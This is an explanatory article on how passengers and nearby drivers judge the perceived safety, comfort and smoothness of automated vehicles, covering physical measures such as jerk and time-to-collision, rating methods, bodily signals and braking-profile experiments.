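# Perceived safety and traffic smoothness: how passengers and nearby drivers judge automated vehicles

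## What do perceived safety and traffic smoothness mean?

Perceived safety is how safe a person reports feeling in a traffic situation. Traffic smoothness is how evenly someone in traffic judges the surrounding traffic to flow. Psychologists and engineers use both terms in research on automated vehicles, which are cars in which software does some or all of the steering, accelerating and braking. They ask people to rate what they felt during a drive, then compare those ratings with physical measurements of the same drive, such as how hard the car braked and how close it came to another vehicle.

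Suppose an automated car is travelling along a motorway at 25 metres per second (90 km/h). Another car, travelling at 15 metres per second, moves into its lane 30 metres ahead, and the automated car brakes.

*Defining, measuring, and modeling passenger's in-vehicle experience and acceptance of automated vehicles* (Bhide, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2023) says that risk may feel higher to a passenger than to someone driving because the passenger has no brake pedal and may not know whether the software has detected another car. This could happen when a passenger busy with a phone feels a pull against the seat belt and looks up to find the other car closer than expected.

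A supervising driver sits in the driver's seat of a partly automated car and must be ready to take over. In the same situation, this person has been watching the road and saw the other car drift towards the lane marking. The uneasy moment comes earlier, before the braking, while it is still unclear whether the software will react. The driver behind, in a conventional car, sees only brake lights. If the automated car blocks their view of the cut-in, it seems to slow down for no reason. *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (2025) argues for counting this outside view too, and its framework includes the trust, comfort and sense of safety of the human driver who has to deal with the automated car.

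### Perceived safety and its neighbours

Researchers have not settled on one definition of perceived safety. Nordhoff, Stapel and colleagues (2021), in *Perceived safety and trust in SAE Level 2 partially automated cars*, collected several from earlier work. One defines it as a belief about how automated vehicles will affect one's well-being, and another as a climate in which people "can feel relaxed, safe and comfortable". A person could hold that belief without ever having sat in an automated car. The passenger's jolt during the cut-in, however, is a feeling about one moment, and ratings of single events measure this kind of feeling.

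Perceived risk is how dangerous a situation feels. He, Happee and Wang (2023), in *A new computational perceived risk model for automated vehicles*, distinguish it from actual risk and link a low level of it to feeling safe and relaxed, which is why researchers usually treat it as the opposite of perceived safety. This is mostly harmless, but the two may not be exact opposites. Fischer, Holder and colleagues (2022), in *Factors Influencing the Perception of Safety in Automated Vehicles Interiors*, describe objective safety as what accident and injury statistics show, and subjective safety as a mental comparison between the risk a person perceives and the risk that person finds acceptable. If they are right, two passengers could agree on how dangerous the same cut-in was and still differ on how safe they felt, because one of them tolerates more risk. Asking passengers "how dangerous was that?"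 would then measure something slightly different from asking "how safe did you feel?"

Trust is a lasting attitude towards the system. A supervising driver can trust the car completely and still feel unsafe during the cut-in, because the danger comes from the other motorist. In practice, trust and perceived safety go together. Nordhoff and colleagues surveyed people who drive partly automated cars and fitted a statistical model to the answers. The standardised coefficient linking perceived safety to trust was 0.69, a strong relationship. They assumed that feeling safe produces trust. Other researchers have assumed that trust produces the feeling of safety, and a single survey is not enough to determine which is right.

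Comfort is the broadest of these terms and the hardest to define. Peng, Horn and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptualising user comfort in automated driving*, asked nine specialists in an online workshop for words describing comfortable and uncomfortable rides. The specialists produced more words for discomfort, and more concrete ones (jerky, abrupt, anxious). Their words for comfort described a calm that passengers may not notice. So removing every cause of discomfort does not necessarily make a passenger comfortable, in the sense of enjoying the ride. One participant pointed out that vehicle engineers use "ride comfort" much more narrowly, to mean the absence of vertical vibration.

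The organisers sorted the words "safe", "secure" and "trust" into one category of comfort. *A revised framework for the assessment of psychological safety in autonomous vehicles* (2026) instead treats perceived safety as a synonym for psychological safety, and comfort as one of its components, along with trust, perceived risk and predictability. Because definitions differ like this, the question that participants answered is a better guide to what a study measured than the label on its results.

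Naturalness concerns familiarity. In the simulator experiment reported in *Drivers' Evaluation of Different Automated Driving Styles*, Peng, Merat and colleagues (2022) told participants that natural driving meant the style "closest to your own driving" and that comfortable driving was a style that caused no unease or discomfort. A person who usually drives close to the car in front might well find a short gap natural but hate it as a passenger.

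### Ride smoothness and traffic smoothness

Ride smoothness is how even a vehicle's motion feels to the people inside it. Traffic smoothness also depends on how the vehicles around it move, so a smooth ride doesn't guarantee smooth traffic. If an automated car eases off early and gently for every possible cut-in, its passenger might barely notice, while the drivers behind have to slow down again and again, some of them more sharply than the automated car did. Conversely, a car might brake firmly once and jolt its passenger, but a following driver who had kept a long gap would have to do almost nothing.

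*User comfort and naturalness of automated driving* (Peng, Wei and Solernou, 2025) distinguishes kinematic factors, which describe how the vehicle moves, from proxemic factors, which describe its distance from other things. Among the physical measurements, deceleration and jerk are kinematic, time headway is about distance, and time-to-collision and required deceleration combine distance with relative speed.

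| Measure | Formula | Value in the cut-in |
|---|---|---|
| Deceleration | fall in speed ÷ time taken | slowing from 25 to 15 m/s in 5 s: 2 m/s² |
| Jerk | change in acceleration ÷ time taken | braking that builds up to 2 m/s² in 0.5 s: 4 m/s³ |
| Time-to-collision (TTC) | gap ÷ closing speed | 30 ÷ 10 = 3 s |
| Time headway | gap ÷ own speed | 30 ÷ 25 = 1.2 s |
| Required deceleration (DRAC) | closing speed² ÷ (2 × gap) | 10² ÷ (2 × 30) ≈ 1.7 m/s² |

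Jerk measures how quickly acceleration changes. If a car's braking builds up to 2 m/s² in half a second, the jerk is 4 m/s³, and the passenger feels a tug. If the same braking builds up over two seconds, the jerk is only 1 m/s³, and the passenger feels a gradual lean instead.

TTC is the time until impact if neither car changes speed. The closing speed here is 25 − 15 = 10 m/s, so the 30-metre gap closes in three seconds. Headway is the time the automated car needs to reach the point where the car ahead is now, so it doesn't depend on the other car's speed.

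The DRAC formula follows from the average closing speed. Under steady braking, the closing speed drops evenly from 10 m/s to zero, so it averages 5 m/s. The car therefore closes the 30-metre gap in six seconds, and losing 10 m/s in that time takes a deceleration of about 1.7 m/s². This is a bare minimum, since the two cars reach the same speed with their bumpers touching. To keep ten metres between them, the car can close only 20 metres and needs 2.5 m/s². Waiting to brake also raises the required deceleration, because the gap shrinks by ten metres every second. The minimum rises to 2.5 m/s² after one second and 5 m/s² after two.

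These measures can give conflicting results for the same moment. If the automated car brakes at 2 m/s², after five seconds it is travelling at 15 m/s, the same speed as the car ahead, and is five metres behind it. The closing speed is zero, so TTC has no finite value and DRAC is zero, and neither indicates any remaining danger. But the headway is only a third of a second, and a passenger may feel less safe than at any time since the cut-in began.

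A second limitation, raised by He and colleagues, is that models using TTC and headway describe movement along one line, and researchers have tested them mainly on one car following another. A cut-in starts with sideways movement, so until the other car is in the lane, there is no vehicle ahead to put into the formulas, even though the supervising driver may already be worried.

A designer also cannot improve every measure at once. *Trade-off between jerk and time headway as an indicator of driving style* explains that a driver who keeps a short headway has to closely copy the speed changes of the car ahead, including small ones that a longer headway would let the driver ignore. Short gaps therefore tend to make driving less smooth.

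### Drivers who manage their own risk

The psychology behind these concepts is older than automated cars. Its central idea is that drivers act to keep either the risk they feel or the difficulty of the task within a range they find acceptable. The Finnish psychologist Heikki Summala and the Irish psychologist Ray Fuller developed the two best-known versions.

Summala (2005), in *Towards understanding driving behaviour and safety efforts*, proposed that drivers try to stay inside a comfort zone whose dimensions include safety margins, progress of the trip, rule following, the state of the car and road, and the pleasure of driving. Drivers settle for a tolerable level on all of these without seeking the best on any. They can do this because driving is self-paced, meaning that people choose their own speed and so largely choose how hard the task is. As evidence that skill alone does not make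 a driver safe, Summala later cited licensed American racing drivers, who had more crashes than average drivers for the same exposure and more speeding tickets, apparently because they used their extra skill to drive faster.

In Summala's account, felt risk works like an alarm. Lewis-Evans (2012), in *Testing Models of Driver Behaviour*, traces this to the "zero-risk theory" that Summala and Risto Näätänen published in 1974. Drivers keep to learned margins of time and distance, mostly without thinking, and feel no risk until they breach one. Fuller started from difficulty instead. A driver compares the demands of the road with his or her own capability, and speeds up or slows down to hold the difficulty within a preferred range. In the later version, risk allostasis theory, the feeling of risk is always there as a gauge of difficulty. ("Allostasis" means keeping a system stable by changing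 it.)

The disagreement is over whether people feel risk all the time or only past a threshold. Fuller, McHugh and Pender tested this in 2008 with video clips of roads, which they sped up or slowed down in steps of 5 miles per hour. According to Lewis-Evans, they expected felt risk to stay flat up to some speed and then climb, but it rose steadily from the start and correlated at 0.81 with ratings of difficulty. Only the participants' estimates of the chance of a crash showed a threshold. Summala answered that people calmly reflecting on clips may have confused "risky" with "difficult". Lewis-Evans also objects that nobody has established how wide Fuller's preferred range is, so a driver who fails to react to a change can always be said to have stayed within it.

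If Summala is right, people rating automated cars should report "no risk" for most ordinary driving, and their ratings will differ between two cars only in events that breach a rater's safety margin. If Fuller is right, ratings should reflect small differences even on a quiet road. The 2008 result favours Fuller, and it came from people watching a drive they could not influence, which is closer to a passenger's position than a driver's.

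### Why developers measure feelings

A driver who feels uneasy in an ordinary car can slow down until the unease passes. People can't do this when the car drives itself, but a passenger can refuse to ride again and a supervising driver can switch the system off. He et al. list distrust, needless intervention and eventual refusal to use the automation as consequences of automated driving that feels risky. Even automation that is safe by every physical measure does little good if the car's owner drives manually. Bhide et al. cite drivers who reported turning the automation off because their passengers were uncomfortable.

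The opposite error, trusting the car too much, is more dangerous. Nordhoff and colleagues studied SAE Level 2 cars, which steer and control their own speed but need a person to watch constantly. They summarise earlier research showing that people are bad at watching a machine for long periods. When the machine behaves reliably, people trust it too much and turn to other activities, even after being told explicitly to keep monitoring. In the survey by Nordhoff and colleagues, drivers averaged 4.22 out of 5 for feeling safe most of the time and 4.34 for monitoring the car most of the time. One per cent said they rarely monitored the road, and another one per cent said they slept. Inattention could be more common among all users, because the respondents came largely from charging stations, owners' clubs, online forums and Toyota's own staff, and people do not readily admit to sleeping at the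 wheel.

A higher rating for perceived safety is therefore not always better. A supervising driver's sense of risk is useful if it rises with the danger, early enough for the driver to act. Some researchers build formulas to predict this feeling from the vehicles' motion, but most ask people to report it in questionnaires, or with buttons and sliders during the ride.

### Simulators and driving policies

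Staging the cut-in on a public road for dozens of volunteers would be dangerous, and no two runs would match. Researchers therefore often use a driving simulator, a mock-up of a car with computer-generated road and traffic, so that every participant meets the same car at the same gap. Peng, Merat and colleagues used one of the more elaborate simulators, at the University of Leeds. Participants sit in the cab of a 2006 Jaguar inside a dome four metres across, with a forward view spanning 270 degrees, and a motion system moves the cab with accelerations of up to 5 m/s². In simpler simulators the cab stays still, so participants see the braking without feeling it, which matters more for judging jerk than for judging a gap. Because participants in any simulator are in no real danger, they may not feel the same as they would on a real road.

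Participants are usually judging a driving policy, which is the rule or trained model that determines how an automated vehicle moves in each situation. A policy can be a short rule, such as "stay two seconds behind the car ahead", or a neural network. In the Leeds experiment, one of the three driving styles came from a neural network that had learned from ten people's driving and controlled the car's speed and rate of turning. The other two were recordings of human drives, which the simulator replayed. A recording has a style but is not a policy in the full sense, because it would not respond if a new car cut in.

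Two policies could respond differently to the motorway cut-in. One brakes at once and needs a deceleration of at least 1.7 m/s². The other waits a second to be sure that the slower car is moving over, and then needs at least 2.5 m/s². Both can avoid the collision, so a count of crashes would not distinguish them. The passenger might well prefer the earlier, gentler braking, but the driver behind might prefer the policy that waits if the slower car usually turns out to be staying in its lane.

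## How are people's judgements of automated driving recorded?

The simplest way to learn whether a passenger prefers early or late braking is to ask after the ride. Researchers can also have passengers report during the ride with a button or lever, or use sensors to look for physical signs of unease. The same drive can score well by one method and poorly by another.

### Questions after the ride

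Stange, Helweg and Vollrath (2022), in *Take a Seat!*, put 30 people in a simulated automated car that approached junctions, usually with a cyclist or pedestrian crossing. After each of 40 trials they asked, "How pleasant was the driving behavior of the automated vehicle for you?" Answers ran from 1 (very little) to 5 (very much). A question like this takes seconds to answer, so researchers can ask it after every trial, but it yields only one rating for the whole event. A passenger who hated the braking but liked the distance at which the car stopped might answer 3, and so might someone who hardly noticed either.

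Scores from different studies are also hard to compare. SAE International, the engineering body that defined the levels of driving automation, has a standard ride-comfort scale. Bhide and colleagues describe it as rating 1 to 4 as unacceptable, 5 as neutral and 6 to 10 as acceptable. But many researchers make up their own scales. Peng (2024), in *Understanding and Improving User Comfort in Automated Driving*, lists one on which 1 meant "very comfortable" and another on which 0 meant "completely uncomfortable". Peng also doubts that a 3 on a five-point scale is equivalent to a 50 on a hundred-point one.

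Longer questionnaires can show which part of the driving caused a low score. In the simulator experiment for *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (2024), participants filled in the Automated Ride Comfort Assessment after each ride. It covers the naturalness of the car's control, the workload for the passenger, predictability, general driving style and overall comfort. It deliberately leaves out suspension and seats so that a bad seat does not lower the score for the driving. Longer questionnaires take too long to fill in to record feelings that come and go within seconds. Peng, Bazilinskyy and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Passengers' Comfort and Perceived Safety in Automated Driving*, write that the field still lacks a commonly accepted, validated questionnaire for either comfort or perceived safety.

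A semantic differential offers two opposite words, and the participant marks a point between them. *eHMI for All* (Colley, Kopp and colleagues, 2026) measured perceived safety with four pairs, each scored from −3 to +3: anxious/relaxed, agitated/calm, unsafe/safe and timid/confident. Participants encountered automated cars in virtual reality as pedestrians, cyclists and drivers, but the same words would suit passengers. Only one pair mentions safety and the others describe mood, so someone who is nervous about the headset could lower the score without finding the traffic dangerous. Marking four pairs takes little time, but questionnaires add up. The 18 scenarios lasted less than eight minutes in total, while the session took about 75.

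Category scales attach a word to each level. To measure perceived risk, Stange and colleagues asked "How did you perceive the driving behavior of the automated vehicle?" and offered the answers harmless, unpleasant, dangerous and "Driving behavior not acceptable". Participants who chose unpleasant or dangerous could add "a little", "medium" or "very", which makes eight levels. The words make a result easier to act on. A developer can't tell whether 6 out of 10 is good enough, but "not acceptable" clearly isn't. However, participants have to learn the definitions first, and the scale assumes that a dangerous ride is always worse than an unpleasant one, so it has no fitting answer for a passenger who found a ride both dangerous and enjoyable.

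The same rides looked worse on the risk scale than on the pleasantness scale. Perceived risk averaged about 2.2 out of 8, slightly worse than "a little unpleasant", while pleasantness averaged about 4 out of 5, or "rather pleasant". One likely reason is that the best rating on the risk scale is "harmless", so a mixture of "harmless" and "medium unpleasant" ratings averages to "a little unpleasant". Both averages may also be too favourable, because the participants chose when the car started to brake.

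### Comparing two rides, and rating clips

People differ in how often they use the ends of a rating scale, from never to almost always. A forced comparison avoids this problem by asking participants which of two rides felt safer. In *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving*, van Elburg, Gkentsidis and colleagues (2025) used a related task. Their 32 participants took one calm and one dynamic ride in a simulator, in random order, and all but one correctly identified which was which. Later the participants judged each ride on its own, and seven made mistakes when there was no pedestrian to react to. This suggests that people notice differences more easily when they compare rides directly.

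People can tell two driving styles apart without preferring either. Researchers can also ask which one they prefer, but the answer would not show how large the difference was or whether either ride was acceptable. The number of comparisons also grows quickly, because comparing every pair of n policies takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, which is 3 for three policies and 45 for ten.

Showing people short video clips is a much cheaper method. In *Development and Evaluation of Comfort Assessment Approaches for Passengers in Autonomous Vehicles*, Su, Brooks and Jia (2023) showed ten people 27 recorded drives of about 30 seconds each. The participants rated every clip twice, from 1 (comfortable) to 7 (very uncomfortable), in a session of roughly an hour. Clips let everyone see exactly the same event and make large samples possible. Researchers working on models of perceived risk have collected clip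 ratings from 2,164 people. Like simpler simulators, however, clips leave out the motion. The seat in Su, Brooks and Jia's experiment stood still, so participants had to judge three strengths of braking by eye.

### What people remember of a ride

People give all these scores after the event, so memory can distort them. The main distortion is the peak-end effect, in which the most intense moment and the last one influence the score more than the rest of the ride. A related distortion is duration neglect, in which the length of an unpleasant experience hardly affects how bad people later say it was.

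In a 1993 experiment by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his colleagues, volunteers held a hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. In another trial, they did the same, then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed slightly but stayed unpleasant. Most volunteers chose to repeat the longer trial, although it included all the pain of the shorter one and additional discomfort.

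A simple version of the rule predicts the remembered score by averaging discomfort at the worst moment and at the end. Suppose two people each ride for ten minutes, with discomfort measured from 0 to 100. The first car brakes violently once, which raises discomfort to 80 for five seconds, and discomfort is 0 for the rest of the ride. The second car causes no discomfort for the first half of the ride, then follows a truck too closely, which keeps discomfort at 40 until the passenger gets out. The rule predicts a remembered score of 40 for both rides, (80 + 0) ÷ 2 for the first and (40 + 40) ÷ 2 for the second. Averaged over time, however, discomfort is below 1 in the first car and 20 in the second.

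The order of events in a test drive probably matters, though these exact numbers from cold water can't be assumed to hold for a car journey. If the drive always ends with the manoeuvre that a policy handles worst, the policy's post-ride rating is likely to be too low.

The remembered score is still useful, because people decide whether to ride again based on what they remember. A taxi operator might therefore care about it more than about the average over time. An engineer looking for the manoeuvre that needs fixing must know when the discomfort occurred. One compromise is to have passengers draw how they felt during the ride. In *Designing for Passengers' Information Needs on Fellow Travelers* (2023), participants got out after each simulated ride and drew a curve of their emotions over the whole journey. This method records the order of events without interrupting the ride, but it still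 relies on memory.

### Ratings during the ride

Continuous ratings avoid most of the memory problem. For *TRUCE-AV* (2025), a collection of simulator data on trust and comfort, participants reported discomfort from 0 to 100 on a handheld device, and the equipment took 300 readings a second. People are much less precise than that. Van Elburg and colleagues recorded participants' knob turns to two decimal places, then rounded to one because hardly anyone could make a smaller turn on purpose.

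A continuous rating shows when discomfort begins, how strong it gets and when it ends. Beggiato, Hollander and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Term One-Year Stability of Discomfort Perception in Automated Driving*, asked 28 people to rate their discomfort from 0 to 100 by pressing a lever harder the less comfortable they felt. In one drive, the car repeatedly closed in on a slower truck, to within 9.2 metres. When the participants returned a year later, the car went as close as 2.7 metres, and the average rating reached higher peaks.

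The people who reported the most discomfort on the first visit tended to do so again on the second. The rank correlation between the two visits was 0.82 for the truck drives and 0.71 for drives through a city, where 1 would mean that the participants kept exactly the same order. This is good evidence that the lever measures something stable about a person. It is weaker evidence that the scores themselves are stable, since the correlation would be just as high if everyone had reported 20 points less on the second visit.

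A lack of lever presses is harder to interpret. In the first city drive, seven of the 28 participants never pressed the lever, and four of them didn't press it a year later either. They may have been comfortable, or they may have been watching the road and forgotten about the lever. Asking them after the ride would at least have required an answer. Reporting continuously could also change the experience, because a passenger who keeps checking for discomfort is unlike one who is reading a book.

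Pressure sensors are used on the assumption that people grip harder when they are tense. Van Elburg and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on merging and braking vehicles, in which the peak force on a steering-wheel button agreed well with participants' later risk ratings. But people find it difficult to control how hard they press. When Su and colleagues had participants practise pressing at seven levels, some occasionally pressed more softly for a higher level. The researchers had to fit a separate curve for each person to convert force into a score.

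They then compared the button with a seven-point scale on a smartphone. They measured repeatability by dividing the lower of a participant's two ratings of the same clip by the higher, so ratings of 3 and 4 give 0.75. The phone averaged 0.82 and the button 0.74. A one-point change lowers this ratio more when the scores are low. Ratings of 1 and 2 give 0.5, while ratings of 6 and 7 give 0.86. That may be why the phone ratings looked least repeatable for the most comfortable clips. Participants used both devices after each clip had ended, so the experiment shows that pressing the button with a thumb is less precise than using a slider on a screen, but not how well either would work during a ride.

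### The Leeds comparison

In *A comparison of two methodologies for subjective evaluation of comfort*, Peng, Hajiseyedjavadi and Merat (2022) of the University of Leeds examined whether yes-or-no answers during a ride could replace a finer scale. They compared two simulator experiments with 24 participants each. In one, participants used a game controller to respond to the statement "I found the behaviour of the controller safe/ natural/ comfortable", where "controller" means the software driving the car. They pressed one button for yes and another for no whenever they heard a beep, and could also press at any other time. In the other experiment, participants said a number from −5 to +5 at each of 24 beeps, and rated comfort and naturalness separately.

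To compare the eleven-point scale with the yes/no buttons, Peng and colleagues counted every number above zero as positive and the rest as negative. Both methods then produced more positive than negative answers for every driving style. Answers on the scale did not vary much, as the most common positive ones were 3 and 4. The buttons also picked up some small differences between styles. The researchers concluded that both methods are useful, provided that people using the buttons can answer often.

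It makes sense that repetition matters, because one yes/no answer carries very little information, while 24 of them give a score from 0 to 24, which has more steps than a single answer on an eleven-point scale. But the comparison can't show which method is better, because the two experiments used different driving styles, roads and questions, and counting both +1 and +5 as "positive" discards the detail that the longer scale was meant to collect. Free pressing is also a problem because an enthusiastic participant who presses ten times counts for more than one who presses twice.

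The yes/no statement also combined safety, comfort and naturalness. Peng later pointed out that participants may have answered mainly about safety, which is possibly easier to judge than the other two. The separate spoken ratings avoid that ambiguity, but each participant can give only one at a time.

### Can bodily signals replace questions?

Researchers can measure bodily signals such as heart rate, pupil size and skin conductance, which rises when the sweat glands become active. If these signals responded reliably to danger, researchers would not need to interrupt people or rely on their memory. People also can't consciously control their sweat glands, so politeness is unlikely to affect skin conductance the way it can affect a spoken or written answer.

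These signals aren't specific to feeling unsafe. Skin conductance also responds to motion sickness and mental effort. Heart rate doesn't change in a consistent direction. It fell in uncomfortable situations in one experiment that Peng reviews, and rose during risky events in another that van Elburg and colleagues cite. The results also depend on the equipment. According to Peng, one team using a wristband found no link between discomfort and skin conductance, while another using electrodes on the fingers found skin conductance more sensitive than heart rate. Fingers have more sweat glands than wrists, and the electrodes fit more tightly than a wristband. Any movement of the passenger or the car can disturb the readings.

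Facial expressions seemed more promising, because fear and sickness should look different. Van Elburg and colleagues tested this in a moving simulator in Leuven, Belgium, which reproduced the recorded motion of a car that a person had driven on an airfield. The car took a wide right-hand bend, then braked for a stop sign, in either a calm or a dynamic style. In half of the rides, a pedestrian crossed at the sign. Each of the 32 participants experienced all four combinations twice. During the rides, they turned a knob to rate their comfort from 0 (extremely uncomfortable) to 10 (extremely comfortable) while a webcam filmed their faces.

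Comfort fell during the bend and the braking, then recovered. The pedestrian doubled the drop in comfort with the dynamic style but made no significant difference with the calm style. Apart from the time spent waiting, the car moved identically with and without the pedestrian, so the extra drop must come from what the participants saw, and presumably from the thought of what would happen if the car failed to stop. Although the knob ratings measured comfort, they are therefore credible evidence of perceived risk when the car drove in the dynamic style and a pedestrian was present.

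The researchers then ran emotion-recognition software on recordings from the most uncomfortable condition, the dynamic ride with the pedestrian. Of the 24 participants whose recordings were usable, 15 showed no detectable reaction. Of the other nine, eight looked happy at some point and four looked surprised. Fear was never the main expression, and it made up 0.19 per cent of the software's total confidence scores, against 92 per cent for a neutral face. The smiles typically came after the pedestrian had crossed, and may have been relief.

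The software is relatively poor at recognising fear and often misclassifies it as sadness or surprise. The researchers also watched the videos and found no visible reactions that it had missed, so this weakness does not explain the result. Participants' knowledge that they were in a simulator is a stronger reason to doubt it. Some also wore large eye-tracking glasses that hid part of the face. People might look more frightened in a real car, but an earlier simulator experiment and a small test with driving videos had not detected fear either.

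Participants' faces showed little, and their reactions weakened with repetition. Only one of the participants who reacted did so with the same intensity the second time. Of the rest, half reacted less and half did not show a similar reaction.

### How consistent were the knob ratings?

The knob ratings were more consistent, though not for everyone. To compare a participant's two ratings of the same ride, the researchers used dynamic time warping, which stretches or squeezes two curves in time to find the best match and then adds up the squared differences that remain. If someone's ratings were 5, 5, 2, 5 the first time and 5, 2, 2, 5 the second, the total would be zero, because the person only turned the knob a little earlier.

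Most pairs of curves were reasonably similar. The researchers set a rough limit of about 55 on the distance between the two curves, and 85 per cent of the pairs stayed below it. They also inspected the curves by eye. Depending on the condition, they discarded all the ratings from between 7 and 11 of the 32 participants. Some had apparently turned the knob the wrong way, and two had seemingly forgotten it until the end of the ride. One gave unrealistic scores and said afterwards that it was normal for a car to "nudge" a pedestrian. Removing obvious mistakes is reasonable, but the published averages therefore come from the most consistent participants. A developer who used the knob without having participants repeat each ride would not know whose ratings to drop.

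### What skin conductance and vehicle motion added

The researchers also recorded skin conductance from two fingers. They discarded the data of six participants because the readings were implausibly low, perhaps because the straps were loose. A computer model used the height and timing of the largest peak in each ride to classify the driving as calm or dynamic. It was right 74 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing. Some of that accuracy could come from timing alone, if the car reached the bend or the braking at different moments in the two styles.

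In a harder test, a neural network had to predict the knob rating itself from the preceding five seconds of data. The table shows its results on data the researchers had held back from training. A prediction counted as correct if it was within one point of the true rating near the middle of the scale, or two points at the ends.

| Data given to the network | Average error, in points out of 10 | Correct predictions |
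|---|---|---|
| Vehicle acceleration | 1.33 | 62.9% |
| Skin conductance | 1.66 | 55.5% |
| Both | 1.35 | 65.1% |
| Both, plus time-to-collision | 1.43 | 60.9% |

Skin conductance predicted the ratings less accurately than acceleration did. Adding it to acceleration made slightly more predictions correct but also slightly increased the average error. The researchers also tested the network on each of 14 people after training it without that person's data. In these tests, predictions from acceleration followed the ratings much more closely than those from skin conductance, and using both was no clear improvement.

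Even the result for acceleration is probably too favourable. Everyone took the same few rides, so the test data contained nearly the same motions as the training data. The network may have learned when comfort usually dropped on those rides, which would not help it on a new road.

Acceleration is also identical for everyone in the same ride, so it can't explain why one passenger felt worse than another. Skin conductance might in principle, and van Elburg and colleagues therefore see it as a promising way to measure perceived risk without the biases of subjective ratings. But they trained their network on the knob ratings, so it would have learned any biases in those ratings too. In the simulator study *Estimating Human Comfort Levels in Autonomous Vehicles*, Su and Jia use passengers' bodily signals more modestly, to refine an estimate based on how the vehicle behaves.

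## How do passengers judge braking and driving style?

The few recorded rides in the Leuven simulator could not show which motions passengers dislike. Researchers have to vary the motion to learn that, for example by making the same car brake harder or more gently in the same place.

### Braking for pedestrians and at junctions

Carlowitz, Madigan and Goodridge (2026), in *Balancing comfort and efficiency*, tested three braking rates with a real automated car on a test track. Their 41 participants, all accustomed to European driving, rode towards crosswalks and blind intersections, where the car braked at 1.5, 2.5 or 3.5 m/s². At the lowest rate, a car loses 5.4 km/h every second, and at the highest it loses 12.6 km/h. At the crosswalk, the researchers also varied how long the approaching pedestrian was visible. At the intersection, another vehicle approached in some runs.

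Participants generally preferred braking at 1.5 or 2.5 m/s², but they accepted 3.5 m/s² when the pedestrian came into view more unexpectedly. This is probably because passengers compare the braking with what the situation requires. From 50 km/h, a car needs about 64 metres to stop at 1.5 m/s², 39 metres at 2.5 m/s² and 28 metres at 3.5 m/s². If a pedestrian appears 30 metres ahead, only the hardest braking stops the car in time, and the passenger can see why it is needed. The same braking for a pedestrian who has been in plain view for 100 metres suggests that the car detected them too late.

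Seeing a reason for hard braking is not enough by itself to make passengers comfortable with it. At the intersection, the approaching vehicle affected comfort less than the deceleration rate did, and participants again favoured the two gentler rates. This may be because a car has to slow down for a blind intersection whether or not anyone is coming, so it can start early and another vehicle is not a reason to brake harder.

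This would also explain why the pedestrian in Leuven made the dynamic ride less comfortable. The car had to stop at a sign anyway, so it didn't need to brake hard, and the pedestrian only made the consequences of a mistake worse. If this explanation is right, the hardest braking that passengers find comfortable varies with how early the car could have detected that it would have to stop.

### One step or two?

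Two cars can reach the same peak deceleration in different ways. In *User evaluation of comfortable deceleration profiles for highly automated driving*, Horn, Rossner and colleagues (2024) recorded a professional chauffeur for an hour and a half. The chauffeur braked in two steps, first easing off the accelerator and coasting for about two seconds, then pressing the brake. The researchers programmed a Volkswagen Golf with two versions of this pattern and a one-step profile like those in current driver-assistance systems.

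| Profile | First step | Second step |
|---|---|---|
| One-Step | builds up at 0.6 m/s³ to 1.0 m/s² | none |
| Two-Step V1 | builds up at 1.0 m/s³ to 0.5 m/s², holds for 2 s | builds up at 0.3 m/s³ to 1.0 m/s² |
| Two-Step V2 | builds up at 1.0 m/s³ to 0.5 m/s², holds for 2 s | builds up at 0.6 m/s³ to 1.5 m/s² |

Thirty-six participants each sat in the driver's seat, with a safety driver beside them, while the car drove itself around a closed track in Germany. On every lap it slowed down for two curves, a speed-limit sign and a stop sign. After each slowdown, participants rated the deceleration from 1 (uncomfortable) to 7 (comfortable). They experienced each deceleration profile once while watching the road and once while playing a game on a phone.

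Every profile's average rating was above 6, and the differences between profiles fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.053). Ratings this close to the top of the scale left little room for differences to show. The rankings distinguished the profiles better. Participants ranked V1 first significantly more often than V2. Some called V2 "sporty" and "jerky", and participants more often thought it began braking too late. They did not rank V1 first significantly more often than One-Step.

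V1 and One-Step have the same peak deceleration but different shapes. V2 has the same first step as V1 but then brakes harder. The rankings therefore suggest that the chauffeur's two steps matter less than how hard the car brakes. Because V2 has both a higher peak and a faster build-up than V1, the rankings can't show which one participants disliked.

Playing the phone game did not significantly change comfort either (p = 0.051), although participants looked at the middle of the road only 7 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent when they had nothing else to do. They also reported feeling the car's movements less strongly. This seems to contradict the idea that distraction makes jolts feel worse, but nothing could take participants by surprise, because the track had no other traffic and the car slowed down at the same four places on every lap.

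The two test-track studies also show how much passengers' judgement of braking depends on the other braking they experience. Horn and colleagues' participants found 1.5 m/s² sporty, but it was the gentlest braking that Carlowitz and colleagues tested. People who have just experienced 3.5 m/s² are unlikely to complain about 1.5 m/s², though the studies also used different cars and roads.

Braking can also be too gentle. Horn and colleagues describe an earlier test-track experiment in which an automated car stopped from 30 km/h. Passengers found a braking profile copied from human drivers, with a peak of 0.81 m/s², less pleasant than a faster one that peaked at 1.35 m/s². They also thought the gentler braking began too soon, perhaps because it takes more distance. A car that brakes steadily from 30 km/h needs about 43 metres to stop at 0.81 m/s² and 26 metres at 1.35 m/s².

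### Acceleration, jerk and direction

Passengers on a track judge what they see as well as what they feel. In *Standards for passenger comfort in automated vehicles*, De Winkel, Irmak and colleagues (2023) removed the view by asking 23 university staff and students to close their eyes. They sat in the front half of a Toyota Yaris mounted on a moving platform, which gave them 136 short pushes forwards, backwards, left and right. Peak acceleration ranged from 0.4 to 2 m/s², and peak jerk went up to 15 m/s³. Participants rated the discomfort of each push against a reference push set at 100, so 200 meant twice as uncomfortable. At the end, they said which numbers they would call "excellent", "so-so" or "terrible", so the researchers could convert everyone's ratings to a common scale.

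Discomfort rose with acceleration but fell with jerk, although de Winkel and colleagues had expected it to rise with both. Pushes with higher jerk were probably more comfortable because they were shorter and moved the seat less. For a push that follows a sine wave, the duration is 2π × peak acceleration ÷ peak jerk. At a peak acceleration of 0.75 m/s², a push with a peak jerk of 4 m/s³ lasts 1.2 seconds and moves the seat 17 centimetres, while one with a peak jerk of 15 m/s³ lasts 0.3 seconds and moves it about one centimetre.

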